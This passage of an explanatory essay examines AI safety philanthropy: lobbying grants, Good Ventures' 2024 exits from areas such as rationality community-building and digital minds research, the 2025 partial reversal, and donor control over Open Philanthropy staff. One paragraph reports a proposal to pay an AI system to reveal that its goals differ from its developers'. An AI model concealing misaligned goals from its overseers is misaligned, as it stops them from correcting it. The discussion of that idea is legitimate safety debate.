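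This helps explain the high bar for lobbying groups. According to Williams, funders expect "super-star level" leaders, and staff with a lot of experience in AI safety or on Capitol Hill. A reviewer of his post pointed out that advocates need funding to build the record that funders require.

Early meetings may also lead legislators to engage further with AI safety. Representative Bill Foster visited CAIP's demonstration of AI risks in 2025 and has since attended other AI safety events. Legislators will hear about AI whether or not safety groups lobby them. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, about 15 times CAIP's annual budget.

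Open Philanthropy did pay for some lobbying. It gave big grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a larger group in Washington, for both its 501(c)(4) and its charitable work, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. That group also works on present-day harms, and Green-Lowe associates it with moderate bills that have broad support, such as funding for voluntary standards. CAIP wanted mandatory rules. The dispute was therefore partly about what to lobby for and whom to trust to do it, which can't be seen by counting researchers and advocates.

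### Campaigns for a pause or a ban

PauseAI US organizes volunteers and lobbies for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. Its director, Holly Elmore, has named the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, among its funders. Their support has been unsteady. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave PauseAI US several early "speculation grants" but nothing in the main round, which left it fully funded only until the end of the year. Manifund's *PauseAI US* records at least $96,000 in donations for the first half of 2025, including a single gift of $90,000.

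Elmore has said that Open Philanthropy gave her "the runaround" because it wanted the AI company Anthropic to win. This allegation about its motive is part of the wider dispute over conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have explained the decision publicly. Its staff may have thought a treaty was unattainable or doubted the team, but these are guesses.

Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution who has worked in public advocacy for over 15 years, told Green-Lowe that Open Philanthropy had negotiated with him for several weeks about an AI safety communications project and then turned it down without a detailed explanation. There seems to be no public record of Coefficient Giving funding or refusing to fund ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so ControlAI's case is not evidence of the funder's views.

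Dustin Moskovitz, one of the donors behind Good Ventures, gave $10 million to MIRI, whose main work is now a public campaign. The gift counts against the view that these donors won't pay for public alarm, though it doesn't show that he supports a ban. MIRI was among those that declined to fund CAIP, so even committed campaigners can turn down a particular campaign.

### Signs of a change in 2026

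*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) repeats Green-Lowe's complaint and his ratio of 3.6 to one. It adds that funders treat repetition as redundant, although most people need to hear an argument many times before they accept it. The post counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as humans, up from a handful in early 2023. That is only 7 percent of Congress, but the increase happened while funders were supposedly neglecting advocacy.

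Coefficient Giving's recent calls for proposals don't make clear whether it now wants to fund more of this work. Its AI governance call closed in January 2026. The subjects listed by Granted AI, a grants database, include policy development, law and international governance, but not lobbying or campaigning. By contrast, its *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, with a deadline in May 2026, names "policy and advocacy". A separate call for building capacity in AI safety covers public communication. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* describes the eligible work as thoughtful, evidence-based discussion of transformative AI in writing, video or audio, and puts the average grant at around $300,000.

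Much larger sums have gone to journalism. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* shows that Coefficient Giving has supplied $23.1 million, or 89 percent, of the money received since 2022 by the center, which places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI. In October 2026 the center pledged a further $10 million for AI coverage by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. More reporting may well make voters and politicians pay attention to AI, but funding it is very different from funding a campaign for a particular law.

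Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025 also include more than $1 million for advocacy on global catastrophic risks by Global Shield, which appears to be an ordinary charity. Comparable recent grants to 501(c)(4) groups are harder to find. This is weak evidence that there are none, because funders leave some grants off their public lists and political groups can legally conceal some of their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes AI safety groups for concealing donors. Money from a large donor could have reached lobbyists in 2026 without appearing in any public record.

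## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not take on new causes in the near term. This is probably the best-documented case of a large funder ending support for work connected to AI safety for reasons other than the quality of the grantees.

The areas Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 are still hard to reconstruct because neither it nor Open Philanthropy published a list. Alexander Berger reported the change in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a post for the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers). Dustin Moskovitz gave most of the explanation during a long argument in the comments. He has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous, and *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around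 Me* warns that some of the other anonymous comments are not his. Readers can still identify many of his comments from replies that address him by name.

### The announcement

The areas Good Ventures was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It promised not to leave any whole program, and it generally planned to keep increasing its grants in its existing focus areas. It had already told the affected grantees about the decision, which it said did not reflect the value of their work.

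Good Ventures attributed the cuts to a shortage of attention. It had added many causes over the previous couple of years to give fast enough to spend down its fortune. Each new cause took a lot of its leaders' time and energy, which they had not planned for. They now wanted fewer strategies, ones they felt "more bought in" on. They acknowledged that they were very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good, and hoped other donors would take some of them.

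If 2023 was a typical year, 5 percent is about $29 million a year. Good Ventures did not intend the exits to save even that much. For example, the farm animal budget stayed the same even though Good Ventures stopped funding work on wild animals and on farmed invertebrates such as shrimp.

The 5 percent understates the change, because it covers only work that Good Ventures was already funding. It leaves out causes that Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to enter, and grants in the surviving areas that staff would no longer propose. Berger warned that staff would apply a higher bar to any grant that could draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", so in effect the donors were giving more weight to a grant's non-financial demands.

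In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Oliver Habryka, a former grantee and the decision's most persistent critic, described how the higher bar worked. He said a good project's risk to the donors' reputation now had to be obviously low, not just low, because program staff did not talk to Good Ventures often enough to argue for exceptions. The hosts admit that the episode is one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written response instead.

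Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, called it "a GV rather than OP decision" and said Good Ventures had not left it to Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits. Habryka predicted that staff would now say they could no longer make "a non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants, and called this a huge shift. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and said "huge" was a judgment call, which suggests the change was more significant than a 5 percent trim might first appear.

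The halt to new causes applied only to Good Ventures' money, so Open Philanthropy could still expand with funding from other sources. When Open Philanthropy later expanded its work on housing and innovation policy, Good Ventures increased its contribution only from about $15 million to $20 million a year, and other donors supplied the rest.

### The areas affected

Any list of what Good Ventures stopped funding has to be pieced together from several people's accounts, including those of Berger, Luke Muehlhauser, Habryka (in his fundraising appeal *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*), and the grantees who answered *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* later in 2024.

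| Area | What Good Ventures did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds work | Declined to enter it as a new focus area | Berger |
| Building the rationality community | Stopped funding it | Habryka's appeal; Moskovitz's comments |
| Some right-of-center AI policy advocacy | Told staff it was not the right funder | Muehlhauser |
| Some macrostrategy and futurism | Restricted it, to an unknown extent | Berger, when he announced its partial reopening |
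| Wild animals and farmed invertebrates | Stopped funding them | Grantees |

Only some of these are strictly exits. The clearest one related to AI safety is the exit from the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in clear thinking, many of whom gather on the website LessWrong. Its members took the dangers of advanced AI seriously long before most academics did, and much of the field's early writing appeared on their sites. Good Ventures had funded some of this work through Open Philanthropy. In 2024 Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for "that community", even if funding it seemed to do good on balance. Habryka's organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was among those that lost their funding.

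Digital minds work is closer to an area that Good Ventures never entered than one it left. Berger described it as a potential new focus area that his staff had wanted to explore. But the distinction isn't clear. A staff member at the research group Rethink Priorities thought the change had also cost the group significant funding for work on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative.

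It is harder to say when the restriction on right-of-center AI policy work began. Muehlhauser wrote in November 2024 that Good Ventures had told his team about it "some time ago", so it may have come before the June announcement. He described the boundaries as fuzzy. (Where they lay is a later subject.)

Macrostrategy is research on the broadest questions about humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy once supported it generously, giving £13.3 million in 2018 to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where researchers developed many of the field's main ideas. The institute closed in 2024, but its closure came after years of university restrictions on its hiring and fundraising and did not result from the Good Ventures decision.

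Some other funding losses from around this time don't belong on the list either. The founder of Leaf, a program for teenagers, reported that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community-building aimed at high-school students, but that was Open Philanthropy's own policy. Habryka also said Open Philanthropy could no longer fund work on enhancing human intelligence, but neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures seems to have confirmed this.

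### Low conviction and high pain

Moskovitz said the donors had focused their cuts on areas where "low conviction" coincided with "highest pain potential". Conviction meant how strongly the donors themselves believed in the work. The pain could be damage to their reputation, but he also listed energy, attention, stress and political influence, all of which he considered scarcer than money.

He said the couple's national political work made him anxious about retaliation, but he believed in it and accepted the anxiety. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time but was not convinced that it deserved money ahead of work on chickens, cows or pigs. Funding it cost little, but small areas like it kept accumulating, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about insect welfare to take over.

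The rule explains why Good Ventures kept funding AI safety, which had puzzled others in the discussion. One pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press about effective altruism had concerned work that Good Ventures would keep funding, particularly on AI risk. If the donors had only wanted to avoid criticism, they should have dropped AI safety first, but their conviction in it was high. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue, but thought less of it was still better.

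Outsiders can't easily test the rule, however. Only the donors can measure their own conviction and pain, so they could defend almost any exclusion afterwards by saying they had too little conviction and too much pain.

Early in the discussion, Habryka suggested that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the abandoned work was valuable, and that they also wanted to avoid things that would hurt their public image or were "weird" in ways that might place more burdens on them. Moskovitz rejected the first guess, saying he generally believed all the areas were valuable in expectation. He called the second "basically right", but later took this back because he felt readers had focused on public image, when he had also meant the other burdens.

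The argument resumed in 2025, when Habryka said on the podcast that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Commenters on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* disagreed about whether this was a fair summary. One collected several passages in which Moskovitz had objected to this simplification. Another thought Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline but was uncomfortable with its implications. Moskovitz wrote that he could not escape responsibility for his grantees, "reputationally or otherwise", so reputation was clearly one of his reasons but, by his own account, not the only one.

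### Why he gave up judging single grants

Moskovitz cut whole categories of grants after trying to refuse only the individual grants he disliked. He said he had taken "a scalpel to the problem" and that it had not worked. When a grant turned out badly in his eyes, he could not connect the outcome to anything he had noticed when he approved it. He did not have time to get to know every grantee, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to let its staff choose for him.

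Refusing to fund a whole area can make sense only when it avoids serious trouble and the donor has low conviction about the grants. Suppose an area contains 20 possible grants, one of which will cause serious trouble, and nobody can tell which. The donor can avoid the trouble only by refusing all 20, including 19 harmless projects. That is a bad choice if he thinks the 19 are among the best things he could fund, but it may be sensible if he is lukewarm about them and has other uses for the money.

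The collapse of FTX seems to have made the problem feel more urgent to Moskovitz. He said that when FTX's founders began funding the same causes, he had hoped the field would soon have many large donors, and that he became fixated on the subject again once they were gone. He admitted that he had failed to predict the strain while he was expanding his giving, and had deferred to others for a long time "until it became too much".

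### A narrower focus or a blacklist?

Good Ventures described its decision as leaving some areas, but Habryka said it was closer to a blacklist. Suppose an organization spends 90 percent of its budget on technical safety research and 10 percent on building the rationality community. A funder that had only left community-building could still fund the research, while one with a blacklist would refuse to fund the organization at all.

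Habryka said Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for projects involved in "almost any amount" of rationality community-building, even if there was a strong case for them on other grounds. He said several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed this to him, and that they might make an exception if the excluded work was a very small part of what an organization did. He thought Good Ventures was in effect ruling out certain methods, associations and conclusions, including some conclusions people had reached while trying to reduce the same risks that worried Moskovitz.

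Habryka had lost funding and had reason to be angry, so his account alone is not strong evidence. Two of his other examples, the summer programs SPARC and ESPR, are also weaker evidence than they seem, because both teach high-school students and Open Philanthropy had a separate policy against funding community-building for that age group.

But Moskovitz did not really dispute the description. He took the word "blacklist" as an accusation of lying and answered that "broad strokes" had been necessary to cut back the areas causing problems. Habryka replied that he would not call the announcement a lie, though he thought Berger's post should have been clearer about what was happening.

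A funder may have practical reasons to exclude a whole organization rather than only some of its projects. Money for research frees up other money for community-building, unless the funder restricts the grant and the organization could not have paid for the research without it. A journalist who criticizes an organization's conference is also unlikely to care which of its projects the funder supported. And a funder that wants to stop being responsible for a group of people can't do so while still funding some of their work.

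"Blacklist" describes Good Ventures' treatment of the rationality community fairly well. It is a much less accurate description of how Good Ventures treated right-of-center policy work, since Muehlhauser said that it still directly funded many grantees who worked with Republicans. The exclusions in both areas bound Good Ventures but not its adviser, Open Philanthropy. Berger said Open Philanthropy was still willing to support the abandoned areas if another donor would pay, and he invited such donors to get in touch.

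Unclear exclusions can also affect organizations working outside them. Habryka said he had heard from several organizations that Open Philanthropy had strongly hinted they might lose all their funding if they started work in an excluded area. A cautious director would then avoid even work close to an excluded area, and the funder would never have to refuse anything. Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's reports, that his decisions had created a chilling effect. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

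### The case of digital minds

Digital minds work is research on whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and on what people should do if they might. It illustrates the 2024 reasoning unusually well because Moskovitz had no moral objection to it. He wrote that he saw digital minds as "within the circle of moral concern", and that he was not saying the work was bad on balance.

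Moskovitz's worry was tactical. He feared that research on digital minds would encourage the public to think that AI safety depended on the story in the *Terminator* films, where AI wakes up and turns against its makers, and so make the rest of the field easier to dismiss. Many people assume AI would become dangerous this way, but most AI safety researchers think consciousness has little to do with it, since a system could cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goal whether or not it feels anything. Moskovitz felt "more than fully occupied" with AI safety and hoped another donor would pay for the digital minds work, which was still cheap, and help with the thinking and public communication it needed.

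Habryka doubted that the research would cause any significant embarrassment. He also thought that a community trying to control AI systems without asking whether they have moral value had "pretty seriously lost its path". Another participant disagreed about the embarrassment, saying that even highly educated friends had found it very strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI systems, and that a hostile journalist could easily write about rich people in Silicon Valley who cared more about imaginary robots than about suffering humans. This is only anecdotal, but Habryka did not have much evidence either.

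Another participant in the discussion raised a more serious problem, which was that if digital minds research makes the public take AI safety less seriously, it does so no matter who funds it. Another donor might even be less careful about publicity than Good Ventures. Moskovitz replied that spreading the work among several funders would reduce some of the risks some of the time, and that his own energy and attention were limited. These are good reasons for Good Ventures to stay out, but staying out does much less to protect AI safety from being associated with the research, which was his original concern.

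Some people doubted that research on AI suffering was worth doing yet, whoever funded it. Ozzie Gooen argued that little or no AI suffering was likely before AI reached roughly human ability, and that people could study the question much better afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought Gooen was about 75 percent likely to be right about the suffering, but did not find that very reassuring. He also pointed out that "afterwards" might mean two chaotic years later, when vast numbers of digital minds already existed.

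Greenblatt also argued that if developers knew what an AI system wanted, they might be able to offer it something in return for revealing that its goals differed from theirs. Wei Dai, another participant, was skeptical because the system would suspect a trick, and faking such an offer would be much easier for developers than making an honest one. Greenblatt's proposal may not work, but if it has any promise, digital minds research is partly safety research, and a donor who is busy with AI safety can't treat it as a separate cause.

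Later events also weakened the tactical case. By 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both hired people to work on such questions, and conscious AI was already in the news, so a philanthropist could no longer do much to keep the two ideas apart by declining to fund research.

### The partial reversal in October 2025

On October 1, 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was now open to funding digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, and a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy and futurism, case by case. He did not mention the rationality community.

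Berger gave no reason for the change. He did not consider it "a huge update", because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors and expected to find money for the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. He had not yet decided which team would handle digital minds work or whether to invite applications publicly.

In the areas that Good Ventures reopened case by case, the donors returned to something like the selective approach that Moskovitz had found inadequate. Whether it works better this time may depend on how clearly they can tell staff what they want. Berger hoped to develop "clearer parameters" over time, but until then applicants know only that they will no longer be refused automatically.

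Since the reversal, the most visible money for digital minds has come from outside Good Ventures. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals: Research and Applied Work on Digital Minds*, which closed on July 24, 2026, offered typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million for organizations and projects, research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year, and support for people moving into the field.

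Longview's call for applicants was close to what Moskovitz had asked of another funder. Longview wanted applicants who understood how digital minds issues interact with catastrophic risks from AI, and it preferred open-minded research to advocacy for a particular view. It offered to fund public opinion tracking and a search for trustworthy experts to speak on the subject. One of its concerns was that excessive sympathy for AI systems could block measures to reduce catastrophic risks, which is a more specific danger than the *Terminator* association.

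Longview advises several donors and did not name those behind the call, so the call is not evidence that Good Ventures has started funding this work. It is not publicly clear how much Good Ventures has spent on digital minds since October 2025, or on the areas it agreed to consider case by case.

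## Donors' own judgement and staff recommendations

The donors decided on the 2024 exits. Good Ventures said in its announcement that the decision was its own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, confirmed this. People who had dealt with the organization for years then began arguing about how much freedom its staff had ever had, and how much they should have.

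### Two kinds of refusal

Open Philanthropy only recommended grants, and Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz made the final decisions about their own fortune (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). They could therefore always exercise donor discretion, using their own judgement to refuse grants that staff would recommend.

It is also ordinary for donors to apply their own judgement to staff recommendations. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI funders his team advised. Hardly anyone seems to have complained about the other funders' refusals, presumably because an organization that loses a small donor can look for another.

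If a philanthropy's staff turn down a research lab because they doubt its methods, the lab can reapply with better results, and other donors have some reason to hesitate. If staff support the lab but the philanthropy's donors refuse, better results may not help, but another donor could reasonably take the staff's support as a recommendation.

It can be hard to tell whether a refusal came from the donors or the staff. One anonymous participant in the 2024 discussion claimed that staff had been told to drop the excluded areas altogether, and suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders had wanted to drop them too. Berger denied this on the grounds that Open Philanthropy was still looking for other donors to those areas. The claim is secondhand and anonymous, so it is weak evidence against Berger's account. But staff and donors who work closely together may well come to share some doubts.

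### Handing over the decisions

According to Berger, getting a grant approved in the very early days meant emailing Tuna. This could not continue once the organization had experts working in a dozen fields.

Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, described three ways a donor can delegate, using research on malaria treatments as an example. The donor can judge each project, with a program officer finding the research and trying to persuade the donor that it will work. The donor can trust people, and fund what a good officer proposes without knowing the details. Or the donor can rely on a process, in which a panel scores the proposals and a formula determines the winners.

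Karnofsky preferred to trust officers' judgement. He thought scoring systems were slow, easy to game and bad at recognizing unusual ideas. He saw a deeper problem with donors judging each project themselves. The donor usually knows far less than the officer, so the officer tends to recommend what is easy to justify instead of what they think is best, and the donor wastes the expertise they are paying for. He admitted that good officers are hard to identify in advance and may favor people they know.

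Under Open Philanthropy's compromise, the "50/40/10 rule", an officer with $20 million to give away had to put at least $10 million into grants that Tuna and Karnofsky understood and felt excited about. Up to $8 million could go to grants that didn't convince them but that they could imagine supporting if they knew more. The last $2 million could go to anything the officer believed in, as long as the possible harm was manageable. Open Philanthropy hoped that Tuna and Karnofsky would eventually need to check only a claim or two.

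They stepped back, though it is hard to say exactly when. Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* now describes a process in which an officer needs approval from senior program staff or members of the leadership team. In April 2024 it still named Tuna and Karnofsky, although Karnofsky was no longer chief executive by then, so its wording had clearly fallen behind the practice. Berger wrote only that the founders' involvement had "ebbed and flowed", and that staff had recently been making some decisions autonomously.

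The donors still made the biggest decision, which was how to balance funding between global health and catastrophic risks. When Open Philanthropy reconsidered that balance at the end of 2022, its staff were preparing a recommendation for Tuna and Moskovitz, who would decide.

By March 2024 the donors were getting more involved again. Tuna had "more appetite to engage", according to Berger, and Moskovitz had been thinking more about philanthropy and moral uncertainty. Berger warned that the couple would now have input on some decisions that staff would recently have made alone. He called their deference to staff appropriate and expected it to continue. Three months later Good Ventures announced the exits, and Berger apologized to grantees for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating them better.

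### Did staff ever have a free hand?

Later in 2024 Oliver Habryka, whose organization had lost its Good Ventures funding, suggested that people stop saying "Open Philanthropy is funding" a project, because the phrase no longer meant what it used to. Muehlhauser agreed about the phrase and said his team was already trying to drop it, though he and Habryka disagreed about the past.

According to Habryka, Good Ventures used to approve practically everything Open Philanthropy recommended. So if Open Philanthropy turned a project down, outsiders could roughly assume that most of its staff didn't think the project was better than the ones it recommended.

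Muehlhauser replied that the assumption about rejected projects had never been true. He said that even the staff working on AI disagreed a good deal about which grants met the funding bar, and that they had never settled this by majority vote. Habryka said he hadn't meant a vote, but that until late 2023 Open Philanthropy employees had told him it would be very strange for the organization to reject a grant that most of them considered much better than average. He added that they had probably overstated this a bit.

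The two men were partly answering different questions. Muehlhauser was describing disagreements among staff, and a manager can overrule a program officer without any donor being involved. Berger similarly said that individual staff had always had to submit their grants to an internal review. These remarks do not show that the donors often turned down grants.

The evidence about the donors favors Habryka. Berger had acknowledged the staff's recent autonomy before this argument began, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) also conceded that donors' preferences now constrained the grants more than before, though they had always constrained them somewhat. So for some years the donors probably did approve the recommendations of the staff as a group almost automatically, though no single program officer could fund whatever they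 liked.

Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka thought Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, particularly for his own team. Berger later put the other donors' share for 2024 at about 15 percent, which leaves about 85 percent for Good Ventures. This doesn't quite refute Habryka's estimate, because he wanted to exclude grants that the other donors would have made anyway. The 15 percent also includes both money that Open Philanthropy raised and money it directed, and may include several years of pledges to its $104 million lead poisoning fund. On either figure, a project that Good Ventures refused had lost by far the largest donor Open Philanthropy could approach.

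### Why Moskovitz wanted more say

Habryka asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy judge whether Habryka's work reduced the risks from AI, or to evaluate it himself if he had time. Moskovitz replied that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy enough to leave the judgement to it, and didn't have enough time to evaluate the work himself.

He also denied that he was overruling neutral experts. He wrote that there was no objective view to defy, only a mix of opinions, historical accidents and flawed personalities. He added that if the rationalists wanted complete freedom in how they spent money, they should find funders who shared more of their beliefs.

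Most of all, he wanted "agency over our grants". He felt responsible for what his money did, and was tired of finding out that he had paid to give somebody he loathed a platform. He told Habryka he had long accepted that he would not live up to Habryka's values, and was only trying to get back to living by his own.

Moskovitz thought his critics misunderstood where his power came from. He said that his vote on Open Philanthropy's board was not a controlling one, and that he would be happy to leave the board or enlarge it to dilute his vote. He thought he seemed powerful because staff had no other donors to turn to, mainly for the "weird" projects. With more donors, Open Philanthropy would be independent of him in practice as well as formally.

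This is largely right. If another donor of similar size had existed in 2024, staff could have asked that donor to fund the refused grants. The couple leaving the board would not have restored any of them, because the couple could still withhold their money as its owners.

The board also chooses the chief executive, and in 2023 it appointed Berger sole chief executive. Because the adviser's main client sits on that board, the staff have a reason to keep that client happy even when they are spending another donor's money.

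Habryka expected staff to go on protecting Moskovitz's reputation when they advised other people, and thought a new donor with more than about $200 million would do better to set up a separate organization. Another participant found this too pessimistic, since plenty of think tanks probably started with one funder and later advised many. There was already some evidence for the more optimistic view, as Muehlhauser said his colleagues had helped to move tens of millions of dollars from other donors within a year, some of it to organizations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding.

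### How a rare veto spreads

Donors can change what gets funded even if they rarely refuse a grant. Suppose a program officer has time to investigate only one more grant this month. The first candidate would do 10 units of good, but there is a 20 percent chance that the donors will refuse it. The second would do 9 units, and the donors will certainly accept it. The first is worth 8 units on average, so a sensible officer, without being cowardly, investigates the second and never mentions the first. Karnofsky worried in 2017 about this tendency of officers to recommend what they can easily justify.

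In practice, officers have further reasons to be cautious about what they recommend. Donors who refuse one proposal may have less patience for the next. An officer who seldom speaks to the donors also has to stay well within their limits.

Applicants make a similar calculation when deciding whether to apply. Applying takes time, and an organization that already has funding may fear losing it by asking for the wrong thing. The example below uses invented numbers to track 20 good projects near an area that the donors dislike.

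| Situation | Staff recommend | Donors refuse | Grants made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff judge the projects on merit alone | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Staff leave out anything the donors might refuse | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Some applicants also stop applying | 6 | 0 | 6 |

At first, the field loses 4 grants because of donors' objections. By the end it has lost 14, even though the donors have stopped refusing anything. Someone who counted only vetoes would wrongly conclude that staff and donors were getting on better than ever.

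Habryka suspected that the effect also changed what staff believed. Open Philanthropy had to stay on good terms with its main donor, and long disagreements make that difficult. He therefore expected the staff's estimates to be least reliable on subjects where Good Ventures had strong feelings about reputation. This is plausible, since people often find it easier to adopt a client's view than to keep arguing against it, but he gave no example of an estimate that had changed.

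The evidence for this comes mostly from Habryka's reports of hints to grantees. Moskovitz accepted these reports, writing that he didn't work in Open Philanthropy's office and trusted Habryka's sense of what its staff felt over his own, and that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He also asked Habryka not to treat the staff as a single block, because many of them agreed with Habryka and wanted to keep working with him. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over the matter.

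The concession is significant because Moskovitz had less reason than anyone to make it. But he was relying on what Habryka had told him, so it confirms that he found the reports believable and adds no independent evidence of how large the effect is.

An exchange about right-of-center AI policy work shows why it would be hard to measure how many people don't apply for funding because they expect to be rejected. Muehlhauser said that money was available for such work but good projects were scarce, and that his team had spent years looking for them. Habryka thought the team didn't know most of the people who could do the work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A lack of good applicants would be expected either if few people wanted to do this work or if people had concluded that there was no point in asking.

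### Whose judgement should decide?

Tuna's experience is the best argument for leaving decisions to staff. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, she said that for most of her time in philanthropy she had cared mainly about global health. She was glad colleagues were working on AI safety, which Good Ventures began funding in 2015, but she didn't share their urgency. The pace of AI progress and her trust in the colleagues closest to it changed her mind. Berger told Smith that he had similar doubts early on.

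If Tuna had insisted in 2015 on feeling as "bought in" as Good Ventures wanted its leaders to be in 2024, AI safety might have lost its largest funder while the field was still getting started.

Staff make mistakes too. Before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy predicted that the exchange's founders would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, and it planned its own giving accordingly. Berger called the forecast very wrong in hindsight. Moskovitz had some reason to doubt that people who knew more than he did would always judge better.

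How far a donor should defer to staff also depends on what they disagree about. A program officer is usually the better judge of whether research is sound, but has no special authority on how much stress or hostility a couple should put up with for a grant, which was a large part of Moskovitz's objection. His worry that digital minds research would make the public take AI safety less seriously falls in between, because it was a prediction about the world that his staff may have been better placed to make.

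The 50/40/10 rule could not have settled such cases. It limited the share of an officer's grants that the donors might not understand, whereas Moskovitz was worried about single grants that caused trouble out of proportion to their size.

Grantees have a different concern, which is planning. A researcher who takes a job at a new organization is counting on several years of funding, and the job is much riskier if the donor may change course for private reasons. One participant in the discussion argued that a funder as dominant as Good Ventures should therefore be fairly open about what it won't support. Someone who knows that the largest funder won't support an area might choose to earn money and donate to that area instead of working in it.

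The same participant compared the exits to mass layoffs. American employers have to give more notice of mass layoffs than of a single dismissal, because many people will be looking for similar work at once. Several organizations in a small field may likewise lose their funding together and turn to the same few donors. The funder has usually helped to make them dependent by supporting them.

Habryka went further and held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for the lack of alternatives to it. He said it had declined to pay for his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, which he hoped would attract new donors, and had discouraged him from doing that work. Another participant wondered why it should have paid when Jaan Tallinn already could. Habryka conceded that this was not a crazy view. Moskovitz said he was sorry if staff had dissuaded Habryka, and accepted "a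 good deal of responsibility" for the time the field had lost.

These arguments give a dominant donor good reasons to warn grantees early, pay for a gradual exit and say clearly what is excluded. They don't oblige the donor to keep funding work he no longer wants to support. Good Ventures is justified in claiming the final decision, but its failure to publish a list of the areas it was leaving is harder to defend, because vague limits lead staff and applicants to avoid work near them.

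### Where authority lies in 2026

Tuna now describes an organization that defers to its experts. She told Stanford PACS that her biggest change of mind was about the importance of letting the people with "the deepest understanding" set the direction, even where it felt less intuitive to her. Her main example was AI safety, where she has come to share her colleagues' view. The interview didn't cover the exits, so it doesn't show what happens when she and Moskovitz remain unconvinced.

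Coefficient Giving's grantmaking and research staff work for two bodies, each with a four-member board. According to Coefficient Giving, Tuna chairs both boards and Moskovitz sits on both, as they did when Open Philanthropy listed its boards in 2025. Moskovitz's offer to leave, which he made in the hope that other large donors would appear, therefore seems to have had no effect. If the boards decide by simple majority, the couple can together block a proposal but need another member's vote to pass one.

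Staff seem to have gained more freedom over individual grants within the areas that the donors accept. In 2025 Coefficient Giving changed how it approved grants from its open call on technical AI safety so that the team could move faster, and by March 2026 other teams were considering something similar. Berger thought that staying nimble would also mean letting people lower in the organization make more decisions and approving lower-risk grants more quickly. Other donors supplied about a fifth of the money in 2025, and some of them contribute to pooled funds. A donor to one of these funds agrees to its broad purpose at the start. This arrangement, which would have suited Karnofsky, lets a program officer make grants quickly without the donor having to judge every project.

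Working with more donors may not make staff bolder. In his letter for 2025, Berger wrote that it would bring a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" toward caution, and that he still wanted to make the occasional bet that seemed weird. Staff who answer to several donors depend less on any one of them, but they must anticipate objections from more people.

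## Reputation and responsibility for what grantees do

People use "reputational risk" for at least three objections to a grant. A donor may worry about their own reputation. They may worry that the grantee will embarrass other grantees or the whole field. Or they may think the grantee is doing something wrong and not want to pay for it, even if nobody would find out. Dustin Moskovitz raised all three when he discussed the 2024 exits, and people who have read his comments still disagree about which mattered most.

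One way to tell the objections apart is to ask whether each would go away if the grant stayed secret, or if somebody else paid for it.

| Objection | Moskovitz's example | Would secrecy solve it? | Would another donor solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the donor's name | People in San Francisco reviling the couple over a district attorney | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to the field | Digital minds work making AI safety sound like *Terminator* | No | Only partly |
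| Moral objection | Paying to give a platform to somebody he loathed | No | Yes |

Some of his remarks fit more than one row. When he wrote that he could not escape responsibility for his grantees "reputationally or otherwise", he seems to have meant both his reputation and his conscience. He also complained of stress and lost time, which all three objections can cause.

### How blame reaches a funder

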